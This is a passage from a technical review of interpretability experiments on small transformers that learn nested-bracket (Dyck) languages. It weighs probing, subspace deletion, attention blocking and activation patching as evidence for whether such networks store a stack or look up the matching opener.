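| 4 | 0.006 ± 0.017 | 0.301 ± 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.015 ± 0.028 | 0.485 ± 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.316 ± 0.447 | 0.625 ± 0.262 |
| 32 | 0.458 ± 0.458 | 0.751 ± 0.220 |
| 64 | 0.931 ± 0.024 | 0.959 ± 0.018 |

At low ranks, deleting the distance directions has less effect than deleting random ones. The readout must separate many tokens using only 64 numbers, so a random direction is likely to overlap with the directions it uses. The leading distance directions seem to lie mostly outside that space. However, the effect of deleting a random subspace varies a lot. If the ± values are standard deviations, a loss of zero at rank 2 is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the random average. The gap at rank 8 is more convincing, at about 1.8 standard deviations.

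The accuracy losses at ranks 16 and 32 appear to vary widely between runs. Their mean is 0.316 and their standard deviation is 0.447, close to the maximum of about 0.465 for losses between 0 and 1 with that mean. The deletion must therefore have destroyed nearly all the accuracy in some cases and almost none in others, so the mean doesn't describe a typical case.

The rank-64 row provides no evidence about whether distance has a causal role, though Sharma and colleagues treat the gap of 0.028 between its two losses as further evidence against one. Deleting 64 independent directions from a 64-dimensional space sets every vector to zero, whichever directions the experimenter starts from. The two losses should therefore be identical, and the gap must come from some other difference between the runs or from a subspace that doesn't quite reach full rank.

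It is also unclear what the deletions at low ranks remove. The distance probe does poorly even on ordinary strings, so its leading directions may carry little information about distance. Removing two of the 32 directions could also leave any such information in the other 30.

All these figures come from ordinary strings, and the results could differ on deeper ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) deletes attention heads from transformers that may or may not have learned a nesting rule, and finds that the effects on familiar data correlate only weakly with those on unfamiliar data.

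### Deleting directions before the attention scores

An appendix by Sharma and colleagues describes an edit at a more useful point in the network. An attention head computes a query vector q = W_Q h for the current position and a key vector k = W_K h for each position it can attend to, and the dot product of the query with each key gives the attention score for that position. The experiment removes certain directions from the queries and keys instead of editing the final vector, then recomputes the attention weights.

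If the columns of U are the probe's directions in the residual stream, the edit removes the span of W_Q U from the queries and the span of W_K U from the keys. Before the edit, the second attention layer puts at least 98% of its weight on the top open bracket. Removing 8, 16 or 32 directions lowers this weight by 0.778, 0.816 or 0.890, respectively, leaving about a tenth to a fifth of it. Editing just the queries or just the keys also causes a large drop. Keeping only the probe's directions does harm too, so the head needs more than these directions.

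This seems to contradict the claim that the network doesn't use the decoded geometry. It isn't clear evidence that the network uses depth, though, because the appendix doesn't name the probe the directions came from. The depth probe has only one direction, so it can't supply eight. The classifier for the top open bracket can supply at most 20 in a network with 20 bracket types. The distance probe has exactly 32, so it is the most likely source.

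The experiment also has no random baseline. With one attention head and 64-dimensional vectors, deleting 32 directions removes half of each query and key. Deleting 32 random directions from the residual stream lowers accuracy by 0.751, so a random deletion might damage attention just as badly.

The layers may also be mismatched. The probes were trained on the last layer's output, but the second attention layer's queries and keys are computed from the first layer's output, and a direction that encodes distance in one layer needn't encode it in another. Fitting a depth probe to the first layer's output and removing its direction from the queries and keys, with random directions for comparison, would avoid these problems.

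### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Even a deletion in the right layer may not remove the information the probe read. Suppose a vector stores a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads y perfectly. Deleting its direction gives (0, y), but a new probe with weights (0, 1) still reads y perfectly. If the rest of the network uses only the second coordinate, the deletion doesn't change the model's predictions, even though they depend on y.

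If the rest of the network uses the first coordinate instead, its accuracy falls sharply, even though y is still in the vector. A large drop in accuracy shows that later parts of the network need the deleted direction, but not that the quantity is gone. Whatever the size of the drop, the experimenter has to fit a new probe to the edited vectors to know what the deletion removed.

In this example, a ridge probe would split its weight equally between the coordinates, so deleting its direction, (1, 1)/√2, would remove both copies. But deleting the direction of even the best possible probe can leave information behind when the vector also contains other quantities. Let y and z be independent with the same variance, and let h = (y + z, z). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers y exactly, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Deleting that direction leaves both coordinates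 equal to y/2 + z, from which a new probe can still explain 20% of the variance in y.

Deleting the first coordinate would work better, because it leaves (0, z), which contains nothing about y. In general, to hide a single number from every linear probe, the experimenter has to delete the direction in which the vectors covary with that number. The best probe's weights usually point in a different direction, because they also cancel out unrelated variation such as z.

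This problem arises in practice in the four-layer transformers described earlier, which were trained to output depth. A probe refitted after the deletion recovers its original accuracy, even when all the first probe's directions (up to ten for the eleven depth classes) have been deleted. Yet deleting a single direction at the most sensitive layer removes about 78% of the network's accuracy above chance, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. The later layers clearly rely on that direction, but the network's vectors still contain the depth when the network fails.

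A small loss of accuracy after a deletion can be just as misleading. The same architecture can learn to track the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. Deleting one probe direction on this task removes at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. A more complete deletion at the last layer removes 96.8%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size removes 3.9%.

Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Singh reports refitting a probe after the deletion. In Singh's experiment, a refitted probe could show whether the final vector holds other copies of the depth. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, a refitted probe that failed to recover depth would strengthen the finding that the readout doesn't need depth to choose a closing bracket. But it wouldn't show whether the attention layer before the readout had used depth.

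### Deleting until no linear probe succeeds

Amnesic probing was designed to make deletion tests more complete. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test which grammatical properties BERT, a pretrained language model, uses to predict words. They remove each property with iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the property.
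2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which W gives zero.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does clearly better than always giving the most common answer.

The experimenter then passes the projected vectors to the rest of the model and measures the change in its predictions. Elazar and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. As another control, they give the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

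BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The table shows three of the six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

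A probe can tell where phrases start with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the most common answer, but deleting this information doesn't reduce the model's word accuracy. Across all six properties, probe accuracy has almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have used the phrase-start information. This could also explain the result of deleting depth in the Dyck-(k, D) networks.

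For brackets, the available test uses the four-layer Dyck-2 transformers trained to output depth. It applies iterative nullspace projection after the first layer, where depth first becomes readable, and then lets the other three layers run. The loss is relative, meaning

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

where chance is 1/11 for eleven depths.

| Directions deleted (of 128) | Relative loss, depth directions | Relative loss, random directions |
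|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.829 ± 0.112 | 0.038 ± 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.932 ± 0.040 | 0.586 ± 0.043 |

If the network is almost perfect to begin with, a relative loss of 0.829 leaves an accuracy of about 25%, close to the 24% achieved by guessing from position alone. Deleting 32 random directions would leave about 97%. The later layers therefore depend on the depth information from the first layer. The three later attention layers could in principle have recounted the brackets from the tokens, but they either don't or can't with what the deletion leaves.

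The deletion is still incomplete. After 100 deletions, the procedure's limit, a new probe still predicts depth with 31.4% accuracy, about seven points better than guessing from position. More depth information must remain after only 32 deletions. Continuing to 100 doesn't help much, because removing any 100 of the 128 directions seriously damages the network. The network's own accuracy is then about 15%, below what position alone would allow, so the deletion has damaged more than depth.

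The training target further limits the conclusion. These networks are trained to output depth, so they need it, and the experiment mainly shows where they get it. A network trained to predict the next token might identify the right opening bracket without using depth.

The method also removes only information that a linear probe can read. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and feed-forward layers apply nonlinear functions, so either could use depth information that survives the deletion. If the deletion worsens predictions much more than deleting random directions does, the network depended on something in the deleted directions. A small effect would leave open whether the network used depth in a nonlinear form.

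### More precise ways to erase depth

The example h = (y + z, z) shows why iterative nullspace projection causes so much damage. The method first deletes the direction (1, −1)/√2. A new probe can still partly read y, so the method then deletes (1, 1)/√2, which leaves nothing of y or z. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed y and kept z.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeat the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and find the same kind of damage. Iterative nullspace projection removes 765 directions to erase part of speech (45 classes), which reduces word accuracy to 14.6%. Removing the same number of random directions reduces it to 4.9%, so the comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

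Mean projection and LEACE, the two methods compared with iterative nullspace projection, need only one direction per class. Mean projection deletes the differences between each class's average vector and the average of the other classes. LEACE also uses the class labels to choose a small subspace, but it provably removes all linear information about the property. With 45 directions deleted, word accuracy falls to 65.4% under mean projection and 71.0% under LEACE, while deleting the same number of random directions leaves it near 94%. Both methods do less total damage than iterative nullspace projection, but far more of their damage is specific to the property.

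The number of directions deleted matters in small bracket networks. In the 64-dimensional network that Sharma and colleagues train, deleting 32 random directions from the last layer removes about three quarters of the accuracy. An iterative method that had to delete that many directions could do little more damage than the random baseline. Mean projection could equalise the class averages by deleting ten directions or fewer, because depths 0 to 10 give eleven averages, and the differences between them span at most ten dimensions. But deleting even eight random directions removes about half the accuracy, so a wider network would give a clearer comparison.

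Any of these methods may also remove information about quantities that vary with depth, such as position. The control that restores the true depth would help test whether this matters. If the network's accuracy recovers, the missing position information can't have mattered much.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have fully erased depth between the layers of a small transformer trained to predict the next token of a Dyck-(k, D) string. The closest result for a next-token model comes from Pythia-1B, where the deletion removes the whole stack along with the depth. For a two-layer network, the experiment would have these steps:

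1. Collect the vectors after the first layer, and erase depth from them at every position.
2. Fit a new probe, and check that it can't predict depth better than a constant guess.
3. Run the second layer on the edited vectors, and measure both the attention to the correct opener and the accuracy on closers.
4. Repeat the run with random subspaces of the same size, and again with the true depth restored.

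For the third step, depth lookup predicts that removing the depth vectors would leave only two terms in the attention score, one that favours openers and one that favours later positions. Attention would therefore go to the most recent opener. In the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, this is the `(` at position 5, which has already been closed, so the network would predict `)` instead of `}`.

More generally, the most recent opener is the top open bracket only if it is also the last token read, because the first closer after it closes it. A network that used depth lookup would still predict closers correctly right after an opener. Everywhere else, it would be right only when the most recent opener happened to have the same type as the top open bracket, which is about 5% of the time with 20 equally common types. That includes every closer whose opener is at least ten tokens back, so the accuracy that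 Sharma and colleagues measure would fall from nearly 100% to about 5%.

Slot counting would fail too, because it also relies on depth. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish the two designs by accuracy alone, but it could provide evidence against both. If a new probe couldn't decode depth and the network still matched distant brackets, the network would have to be using either a nonlinear form of depth or a method that doesn't need depth.

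Changing the depth would be more convincing than erasing it. If the experimenter replaced the depth code at position 6 with the code for depth 1 and left the other positions alone, depth lookup would find the `(` at position 1 and predict `)`. On longer prefixes, each false depth would select a different open bracket, and the predicted closer would change to match. General damage to the vectors could make the network fail, but it would be very unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer expected for each false depth.

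## Does the model store a stack or look the bracket up?

A network can find the type of the top open bracket by storing a list of open brackets and reading the last entry, or by looking back at the opening bracket when a closing one is due. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their two-layer networks look back. Their experiments support this well but do not show what stored information the networks use to find the right opening bracket.

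### What "stack-like" could mean

Papers use the word "stack" for findings of very different strength. Tiwari and colleagues write of "stack representations" when a probe can decode depth, which is only the size of a stack. Claims about the contents of a stack also range from weak to strong:

1. The type of the top open bracket is available where the network has to predict a closer.
2. A single position holds all the open brackets, in order.
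3. Each opener adds an entry to this list, and each closer removes one.
4. Later predictions depend on the list, so editing an entry changes the closer that the network predicts once that entry reaches the top.

The weakest claim is true of any network that predicts closing brackets accurately, at least in its last layer. A recurrent network also has to carry the deeper stack entries forward, but a transformer can attend to earlier positions instead.

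If `}` follows the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, the `(` at position 1 becomes the top open bracket. The model can attend from position 7 directly to position 1, so the vectors at positions 2 through 6 needn't contain any information about that `(`.

A transformer can't update a list token by token for long. Each attention layer reads the vectors that earlier positions had when the layer began, so passing a list from one position to the next takes one layer. A two-layer network could pass a list on only once, and the training strings here average 147 tokens. If every position held the correct stack, each would have to compute it from the prefix more or less independently. The decoded stacks would still change by one push or pop per token, because the correct stacks do. A probe that reads the whole stack therefore can't show that the network updates it token by token.

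A position can hold the whole stack without any later position reading it. This happens at every position in slot counting. If an experimenter changed the `(` to `[` in the stack held at position 6, the network would still predict `)` after the `}`, because position 7 recounts the earlier brackets.

### Blocking attention to the opener

In the networks that Sharma and colleagues train, the first attention layer spreads its weight widely, while the second puts between 98% and 99.7% of its weight on the top open bracket. Equal attention to all positions would put about 1.3% there. The network has to predict a closing bracket from the position just before it, so the relevant opening bracket is the top one still open at that position.

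To test whether this attention matters, the researchers block it by setting the score for the top open bracket to minus infinity before the softmax. This gives that position a weight of zero and scales up the other weights so that they still sum to 1. Accuracy on closers at least ten tokens from their opener falls by 0.967 on average across the four harder languages. Blocking a randomly chosen position instead lowers it by 0.014.

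Subtracting each loss from the original accuracy shows what remains.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after blocking the opener | Random guess among the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The remaining accuracy is almost exactly what guessing the bracket type would give, so the network seems to lose all usable information about the type when it can't attend to the opener. This match is stronger evidence than the size of the drop alone, since general damage to the network could leave any accuracy.

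The accuracy loss from blocking a random position could come from sometimes blocking the correct opener. If the random choice can include the opener, it will select it between 1.3% and 1.7% of the time, depending on the language. Each time, accuracy should fall to nearly zero, which predicts an average loss of about 0.014. Blocking the other positions may therefore have no effect on accuracy, but they receive so little attention that this is an easy control to pass. A harder test would block every position except the opener and check whether accuracy stays high.

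The method makes it harder to rule out a backup copy of the bracket type. Removing 98% of the attention weight causes the softmax to make the remaining weights about fifty times larger. The attention head then outputs information about the wrong brackets at full strength, which could hide a weaker copy of the correct type elsewhere in the vector. Replacing the head's output with its average over many strings would remove the correct type without adding a wrong one.

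Blocking a single connection is also most informative in a network with few routes for information to travel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a language model predicts the closing angle bracket after `< u , v`. Attention carries information from the opening bracket to the last token in three different layers, so blocking it in one layer might have little effect even if the model depends on retrieving the opening bracket.

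### Copying vectors from one run to another

Activation patching can show when the bracket type reaches the position where the network predicts the closer. Sharma and colleagues take a string, replace one opener with an opener of another type, and run the network on both versions. They keep the pairs in which the network no longer predicts the original closer. Then they copy one vector at a time from the original run into the changed run and measure how far this restores the original prediction.

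Up to the closer, the changed string is still a legal Dyck prefix, so a network that predicts the closer for the new opener is correct. The experiment therefore tests which vector carries the difference between the correct predictions for the original and changed strings.

The researchers try five points in the network, at positions within three tokens of the closing bracket, including the position that predicts it.

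| Point at which the original vector replaces the changed one | Recovery | Would any network give this result? |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | None | Yes, if the changed opener is further back |
| After the first attention layer | Essentially none | No |
| After the first feed-forward layer | Essentially none | No |
| After the second attention layer | Complete | Yes |
| After the second feed-forward layer | Complete | Yes |

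Full recovery after the second attention layer is guaranteed. No attention layer remains, so the prediction depends only on the vector at that position, and restoring that vector reproduces the original output exactly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the perfect score "an architectural identity".

The lack of recovery right after the embedding can also be automatic, because both strings usually have the same token at this position. The two vectors are then identical, so copying one over the other changes nothing.

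Only the two results from the first layer are therefore useful evidence. After that layer, attention has mixed in some information from earlier tokens, so the vector could already contain the type of the top open bracket. If it did, copying the vector should move the prediction towards the original answer. It doesn't, so the type must arrive through the second attention layer, which is consistent with the blocking experiment.

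This result concerns only the bracket's type. Replacing one opener with another changes neither the depths nor the position of the correct opener. The model could therefore need a vector that carries depth to find that opener, even though copying the vector from one run to the other would have no effect.

Extending the experiment to the opener's position would help show where the network stores the bracket type before using it. For distant pairs, that position lies outside the three-token window. If copying the opener's vector after the first layer restored the prediction, but copying the vectors between the opener and the closer didn't, the second attention layer would have to be reading the type from the opener's position.

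### Following and deleting the bracket type

Sharma and colleagues also apply their probes to the changed strings. The probe for the top open bracket predicts the new type at the replaced opener, but the correct answer there is just the current token. The depth probe's accuracy doesn't change, as expected when the number of open brackets stays the same.

A better place to check is later in the string, after other brackets have opened and closed and the changed opener is on top again, as at the `}` in `( [ ] { } )`. The probe should follow the change there too, because it reads the last layer and the network itself predicts the new closer. But this wouldn't show whether the network stores a stack or looks back at the opener, because it would get the new type either way.

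Deleting the direction that this probe uses lowers accuracy much less than blocking attention does, though Sharma and colleagues give neither an exact figure nor a random baseline. As explained earlier, the small loss can't mean that the network doesn't use the bracket type in the residual stream. The patching experiment supports this, because the vector that restores the prediction after the second attention layer is a residual-stream vector.

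With 20 bracket types, deleting a single direction may have little effect. Suppose each type has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Deleting the direction that separates `(` from `[` makes these two indistinguishable but leaves the other 18 unaffected. If the types are equally common, the network has to guess in a tenth of cases and is right in half of those, so accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points. A trained network may not represent the types this neatly, but the comparison with blocking is unfair either way, because blocking the opener cuts off the information about every type at once.

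A fairer comparison would delete the whole subspace that separates the types and then fit a new probe, as *Refit the Probe* does for depth, to check that the type is gone. If the type were gone from the last layer, accuracy would have to fall to chance, as it does after blocking.

### Does looking up replace storing?

The blocking and patching results are strong evidence that these networks fetch the bracket type from the opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues go further and contrast this "routing" with the depth and distance information that probes find in the residual stream. An obvious objection is that the network has to compute the route from something it has stored.

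When attention is spread over about 75 positions, an opener that receives 98% of the weight gets about 3,600 times as much as the average other position. Softmax weights grow exponentially with the scores, so the opener's score must be about 8 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3,600 is 8.2). The queries and keys are computed from the vectors after the first layer, so those vectors must contain enough information to produce this gap.

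The network can't identify the opener that needs closing by type, because other brackets of the same type may already have closed. It can't rely on recency either, because the latest opener may have closed too. It needs information about how the brackets nest. In the depth lookup algorithm, as Friedman and colleagues describe it, this information is the depth, which the first layer stores at every position and the second layer uses for its queries and keys.

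A network of this kind does store the stack, but spreads it over the prefix. After the first layer, the openers in the example have these types and depths:

| Position | Type | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 |

The current depth at position 6 is 2. Taking the latest opener at each depth up to 2 gives `(` and `{`, which is the whole stack in order. The vectors together determine this list, though no single vector contains it, and the second layer retrieves one entry at a time. It is therefore better to ask whether one position holds the whole stack or many positions hold its parts, because the choice between "routing" and "storage" is misleading.

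Sharma and colleagues accept part of this reply. They found that attention to the opener collapses when they remove probe directions from the queries and keys, and they write that the decodable geometry is "likely consumed by the attention mechanism". That experiment has the weaknesses described earlier, including the lack of a random baseline, so it doesn't show that depth is the information attention uses. The timing doesn't show this either, since the depth probe's score and the attention to the opener both level off within the first 5,000 training steps.

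The pretrained model Pythia-1B provides separate evidence that finding an opener depends on stored content. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* examines an attention head in a late layer that helps retrieve openers. The experiment replaces the key at the matching opener with the key from a different type of opener at the same position in another string. Over 6,212 such replacements, the head's average attention to the opener falls from 18.3% to 6.3%. Position alone therefore can't explain the attention. But the other string may also have a different depth at that position, so the result doesn't show which part of the content the head needs.

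Sharma and colleagues repeat their tests on English sentences in which a verb must agree with a subject, sometimes with other nouns in between. In three of four training runs, blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer reduces accuracy to chance. As before, patching produces no recovery after the embedding and full recovery after the second attention layer. This task doesn't need a stack, because the network has to retrieve only one noun. The pattern is therefore a sign of retrieval in general and gives little evidence about how a network tracks nesting. The researchers note that both tasks depend on finding a single token, which may favour concentrated attention.

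### Swapping a deeper entry

Testing the strongest claim about stacks requires a different experiment. The experimenter picks a bracket that isn't yet on top of the stack and edits the model's record of it at a later position, so that the record conflicts with the original token. The test is which closer the model predicts when that bracket is due to close. Changing the token itself isn't enough, because the closer should then change whether the model stores a stack or looks the bracket up.

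In the running example, the experimenter would leave the `(` at position 1 alone and change the stack at position 6 from `( {` to `[ {`. The string then continues with `}`, and the network has to predict the next closer.

| How the network works | Closer predicted after position 6 | Closer predicted after the `}` |
|---|---|---|
| Later positions read the stack held at position 6 | `}` | `]` |
| Depth lookup | `}` | `)` |
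| Slot counting | `}` | `)` |

The unchanged prediction after position 6 helps check that the edit hasn't caused general damage. Other positions might also hold copies of the stack, so the experimenter should make the same change at every position from 2 to 6. The opposite edit would change the type stored at position 1 after the first layer and leave the later positions unedited. A network that reads the opener again should then predict `]`, while one that relies on stacks at later positions should still predict `)`.

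The edit must come before the last attention layer, or later positions can't read it. It also requires knowing how the network encodes each entry. For Pythia-1B, the same study fits the part of the vector that depends on the stack as

ĥ = b + Σ_i (o_i + e_{i,type(i)}),

where b is a constant, o_i marks slot i as occupied, and e_{i,type(i)} encodes the bracket type in that slot. To turn the bottom entry from `(` into `[`, an experimenter could subtract e_{1,(} from the vector and add e_{1,[}. A probe fitted to unedited strings should confirm that the bottom entry has changed and the others haven't.

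No one appears to have run this swap on brackets. The Pythia experiment deletes the code for all the entries at once, without exchanging one type for another. Singh lists passing edited vectors through the rest of the network as future work. Outside bracket languages, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar edit, replacing one randomly chosen word in a language model's encoding of a five-word list. A bracket version could measure the swap's effect directly from the closing bracket the network later predicts.

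The swap would probably not change the later closer in the two-layer networks that Sharma and colleagues train. When that closer is due, the second attention layer gives the opener at least 98% of its weight, so the edited positions together would get at most 2%. The outcome is harder to predict for Pythia-1B, where a probe finds stack entries in an early layer and later heads also attend to openers. Those heads might use the early stack code only to find the opener, or later layers might read the bracket type from the code. Changing the type of the top stack entry without changing the opener would help distinguish these possibilities.

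## How closely do trained models match the hand-built ones?

Two-layer networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10) resemble depth lookup in their main steps. The first layer gathers information from the whole prefix, and the second attends to the matching opener. The details differ, though, and networks trained on languages with only two or three bracket types often attend in other ways.

| Prediction | Construction | Trained networks | Match |
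|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention is uniform | Depth lookup, slot counting | Broad in nearly all runs, with extra weight on recent tokens or the start marker | Close |
| Depth is readable after layer 1 | Depth lookup, slot counting | 99.2% accuracy in depth-trained networks, and visible in plots for next-token networks | Yes |
| The top open bracket is not yet readable after layer 1 | Depth lookup, slot counting | About 53% accuracy, with chance at 50% | Yes |
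| Second-layer attention picks out the top open bracket | Depth lookup | At least 98% of the weight with 20 or more bracket types, but varied with two or three | Depends on the language |
| The top open bracket is readable after layer 2 | Depth lookup, slot counting | 98.9% accuracy in networks trained on the next legal closer | Yes |
| Depth is still readable at the end | Slot counting (optional in depth lookup) | Correlation of 0.67 | Partly |
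| Deeper entries are readable after layer 2 | Slot counting | Untested in next-token networks | Unknown |
| Brackets cancel in pairs, layer by layer | Pair matching | Two layers are enough for depth 10 | No |

Pair matching is the easiest to reject because its next-token version needs ten layers for a depth limit of 10. Depth lookup and slot counting are harder to tell apart because their predictions match in four of the other seven rows.

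### Nearly uniform attention in the first layer

In the depth-trained networks from *Refit the Probe*, the four first-layer heads are nearly identical. They differ more under two alternative position codes, ALiBi and RoPE, where their share of attention on open brackets varies by about 4 percentage points, but no head specialises in open brackets.

The heads attend slightly more to recent tokens, which makes counting less exact. A closer always comes after its opener, so it gets more weight and the two no longer cancel exactly. Suppose each token in `( [ ] { ( )` gets 10% more weight than the one before it. The weighted average of the +1s and −1s at position 6 is then 0.27 instead of 0.33. Multiplying by the position gives a depth of 1.6 instead of 2, and the feed-forward layer has to correct the error.

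Friedman and colleagues find a different departure in two-layer networks with vectors of 32 numbers, trained to predict the next token in Dyck-(20, 10). The first-layer head attends broadly but gives extra weight to the start marker. This could help the network remove the position from its depth count. Suppose the marker gets w times as much weight as any other token. At position t, the head's output can then contain two numbers:

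depth / (w + t) and w / (w + t).

Their ratio is depth / w, which no longer depends on position. The hand-built network needs 1/i as an extra input to remove that dependence.

If w is large, depth / (w + t) is almost proportional to depth. With w = 100, the divisor only grows from 101 to 130 over the first 30 tokens. A linear probe could then read depth before the first feed-forward layer, which shouldn't be possible under depth lookup. No published study seems to have probed a trained network at that point.

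As in the hand-built network, the vectors that this head averages place openers and closers on opposite sides, but they also encode bracket type and position, which the construction does not need. The average therefore contains rough counts for each type. A probe for lower stack entries could use these counts as a shortcut, so probing experiments have to rule that out.

### How the second layer finds the opener

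Friedman and colleagues plotted the second attention head's keys and queries from 1,000 training strings along their directions of greatest variation to see how the head finds its target. The direction of each vector corresponds to depth, and its length grows with position. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, so a query's score is highest for the latest keys at its own depth. The hand-built network favours later positions by adding j/n to the score, which has much the same effect.

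Another component of the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. This rules out about half the candidates, but the network can tell whether the depth is odd or even from position alone, so the separation isn't evidence that the network has computed the depth.

The researchers also grouped the keys and queries into 16 clusters each. The query clusters mostly correspond to particular depths, and the nearest key cluster usually has the same depth. An untrained network might also encode depth in its keys and queries, but its key and query matrices would be random and unrelated, so queries at depth 4 would have no reason to lie near keys at depth 4. The alignment is therefore better evidence of learned depth lookup than a depth probe alone.

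Sharma and colleagues report a moderate correlation with depth in the last layer. Because that layer comes after the lookup, the result is compatible with depth lookup, though it fits slot counting less well.

### Where the simplified model goes wrong

Plots like these leave out most of the 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the omitted parts matter by putting simplified keys and queries back into the running network. They used three simplifications:

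- **Fewer dimensions:** project all keys and queries onto the few directions along which they vary most.
- **Clusters:** replace each key or query with the centre of its cluster.
- **One-hot attention:** leave the keys and queries alone, but give all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention patterns of the simplified and original networks, which is zero when the patterns are identical. They also measured how often the two networks predicted the same token.

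Some test strings had the same sequence of openers and closers as a training string but different bracket types. Others had new sequences, and the rest were nested more deeply than the training strings. The original network was almost perfect on new sequences and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings, counting only closers at least ten tokens from their opener.

Four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to nearly match the original's predictions on familiar sequences, but the two diverged considerably on new sequences, where the original still worked. Someone who studied only the four-dimensional version would have predicted failures that the original didn't have. Clustering had the same problem.

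On new sequences, the simplified attention usually went to a position that was too early by an even number of tokens. This suggests that the simplification kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the information that separates, say, depth 4 from depth 6.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On some of those strings, the original gave the most weight to the correct opener but too much to other tokens. One-hot attention removed the weight on other tokens, so judging the original by the simplified network would overestimate how well it handled depth.

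At unfamiliar depths, the original network's keys and queries continue the pattern from shallower depths but lie closer together. The angle code in depth lookup would do the same if computed beyond the depth limit. With D = 10, depths 4 and 5 are about 9° apart, while depths 12 and 13 are about 4° apart. An approximate version of this code would therefore produce roughly the same partial success on deeper strings as the trained network.

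The 2026 depth probes of Sharma and colleagues show both weaknesses. They carry over poorly to deeper strings, and the directions with the most variation contain little of the depth information that the probes can read.

### Many attention patterns can solve the same language

Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that a network can handle nested brackets without stack-like attention, in which each position attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

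Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers with what they call a minimal first layer. At each position, the output of this layer depends only on the current token and the depth. Write o(i, d) for this output at an opener of type i that raises the depth to d, and c(i, d) at a closer of type i that lowers it to d. A matching pair is then o(i, d) and c(i, d − 1). Let A = W_Kᵀ W_Q, so that a position with vector y gives a position with vector x the attention score xᵀAy. The balance condition is

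(o(i, d) − c(i, d − 1))ᵀ A (c(j₁, d₁) − c(j₂, d₂)) = 0

for all types i, j₁ and j₂ and all depths d, d₁ and d₂ from 1 to D.

For any earlier matched pair, every closer must have the same difference between its attention scores for the two brackets. If one closer gives `[` a score of 3 and its partner `]` a score of 1, another can give them 7 and 5, but not 7 and 6. The condition doesn't limit how high the scores are, so attention to a matched pair can be strong or weak.

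The reason is that closed brackets shouldn't affect later predictions. Compare these two prefixes:

- `( [ ] [ ] [ ] …`
- `{ [ ] [ ] [ ] …`

However many pairs follow, the next closer must be `)` in the first case and `}` in the second. At the last token, the attention layer adds up one vector for each earlier token, namely exp(score) times the token's value vector. Each extra `[ ]` pair adds the same amount s, so after β extra pairs the sum is

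v + βs,

where v contains the contribution of the bracket that is still open. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to length 1, which also makes the denominator of the softmax irrelevant.

If s isn't zero, βs eventually swamps v. The normalised vectors for the two prefixes become almost identical, and the network can't give them different answers. The pair's contributions must therefore cancel:

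exp(score of opener) × value of opener = −exp(score of closer) × value of closer.

The balance condition requires the value vectors of an opener and its matching closer to point in opposite directions, and the difference between their attention scores to equal the logarithm of the ratio of the vectors' lengths. For example, a closer's value vector can be twice as long as its opener's if it always gets half as much attention. The ratio depends only on the matched pair, so the score difference must be the same for every closer that attends to earlier tokens.

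With mild extra assumptions, the condition is necessary for perfect prediction at every length. It is also sufficient, given suitable first-layer vectors, value vectors and a six-layer feed-forward network. In the simplest solution, attention is uniform in both transformer layers, and the value vectors of a matched pair are equal and opposite. This solution is close to slot counting. It works without a position code but needs a start marker, because otherwise `(` and `( (` would have the same average. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

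The theorem does not cover the hand-built depth lookup. The lookup's second layer needs position information to find the most recent opening bracket at a given depth, and the theorem assumes a minimal first layer, which removes that information. Allowing positions adds more solutions, so the theorem's conclusion still holds: attention need not look like a stack.

Another theorem extends the condition to strings of a fixed length N. If the network's error is small enough, the effect of a matched pair must shrink at least in proportion to 1/N. But with two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and openers drawn with probability one half, the shortest strings the theorem covers have 33 tokens, and the loss must be below 10⁻³⁹. The threshold is this low because the proof has to guarantee good predictions even on the rarest prefixes. No trained network meets it, so experiments have to show whether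 balance matters in practice.

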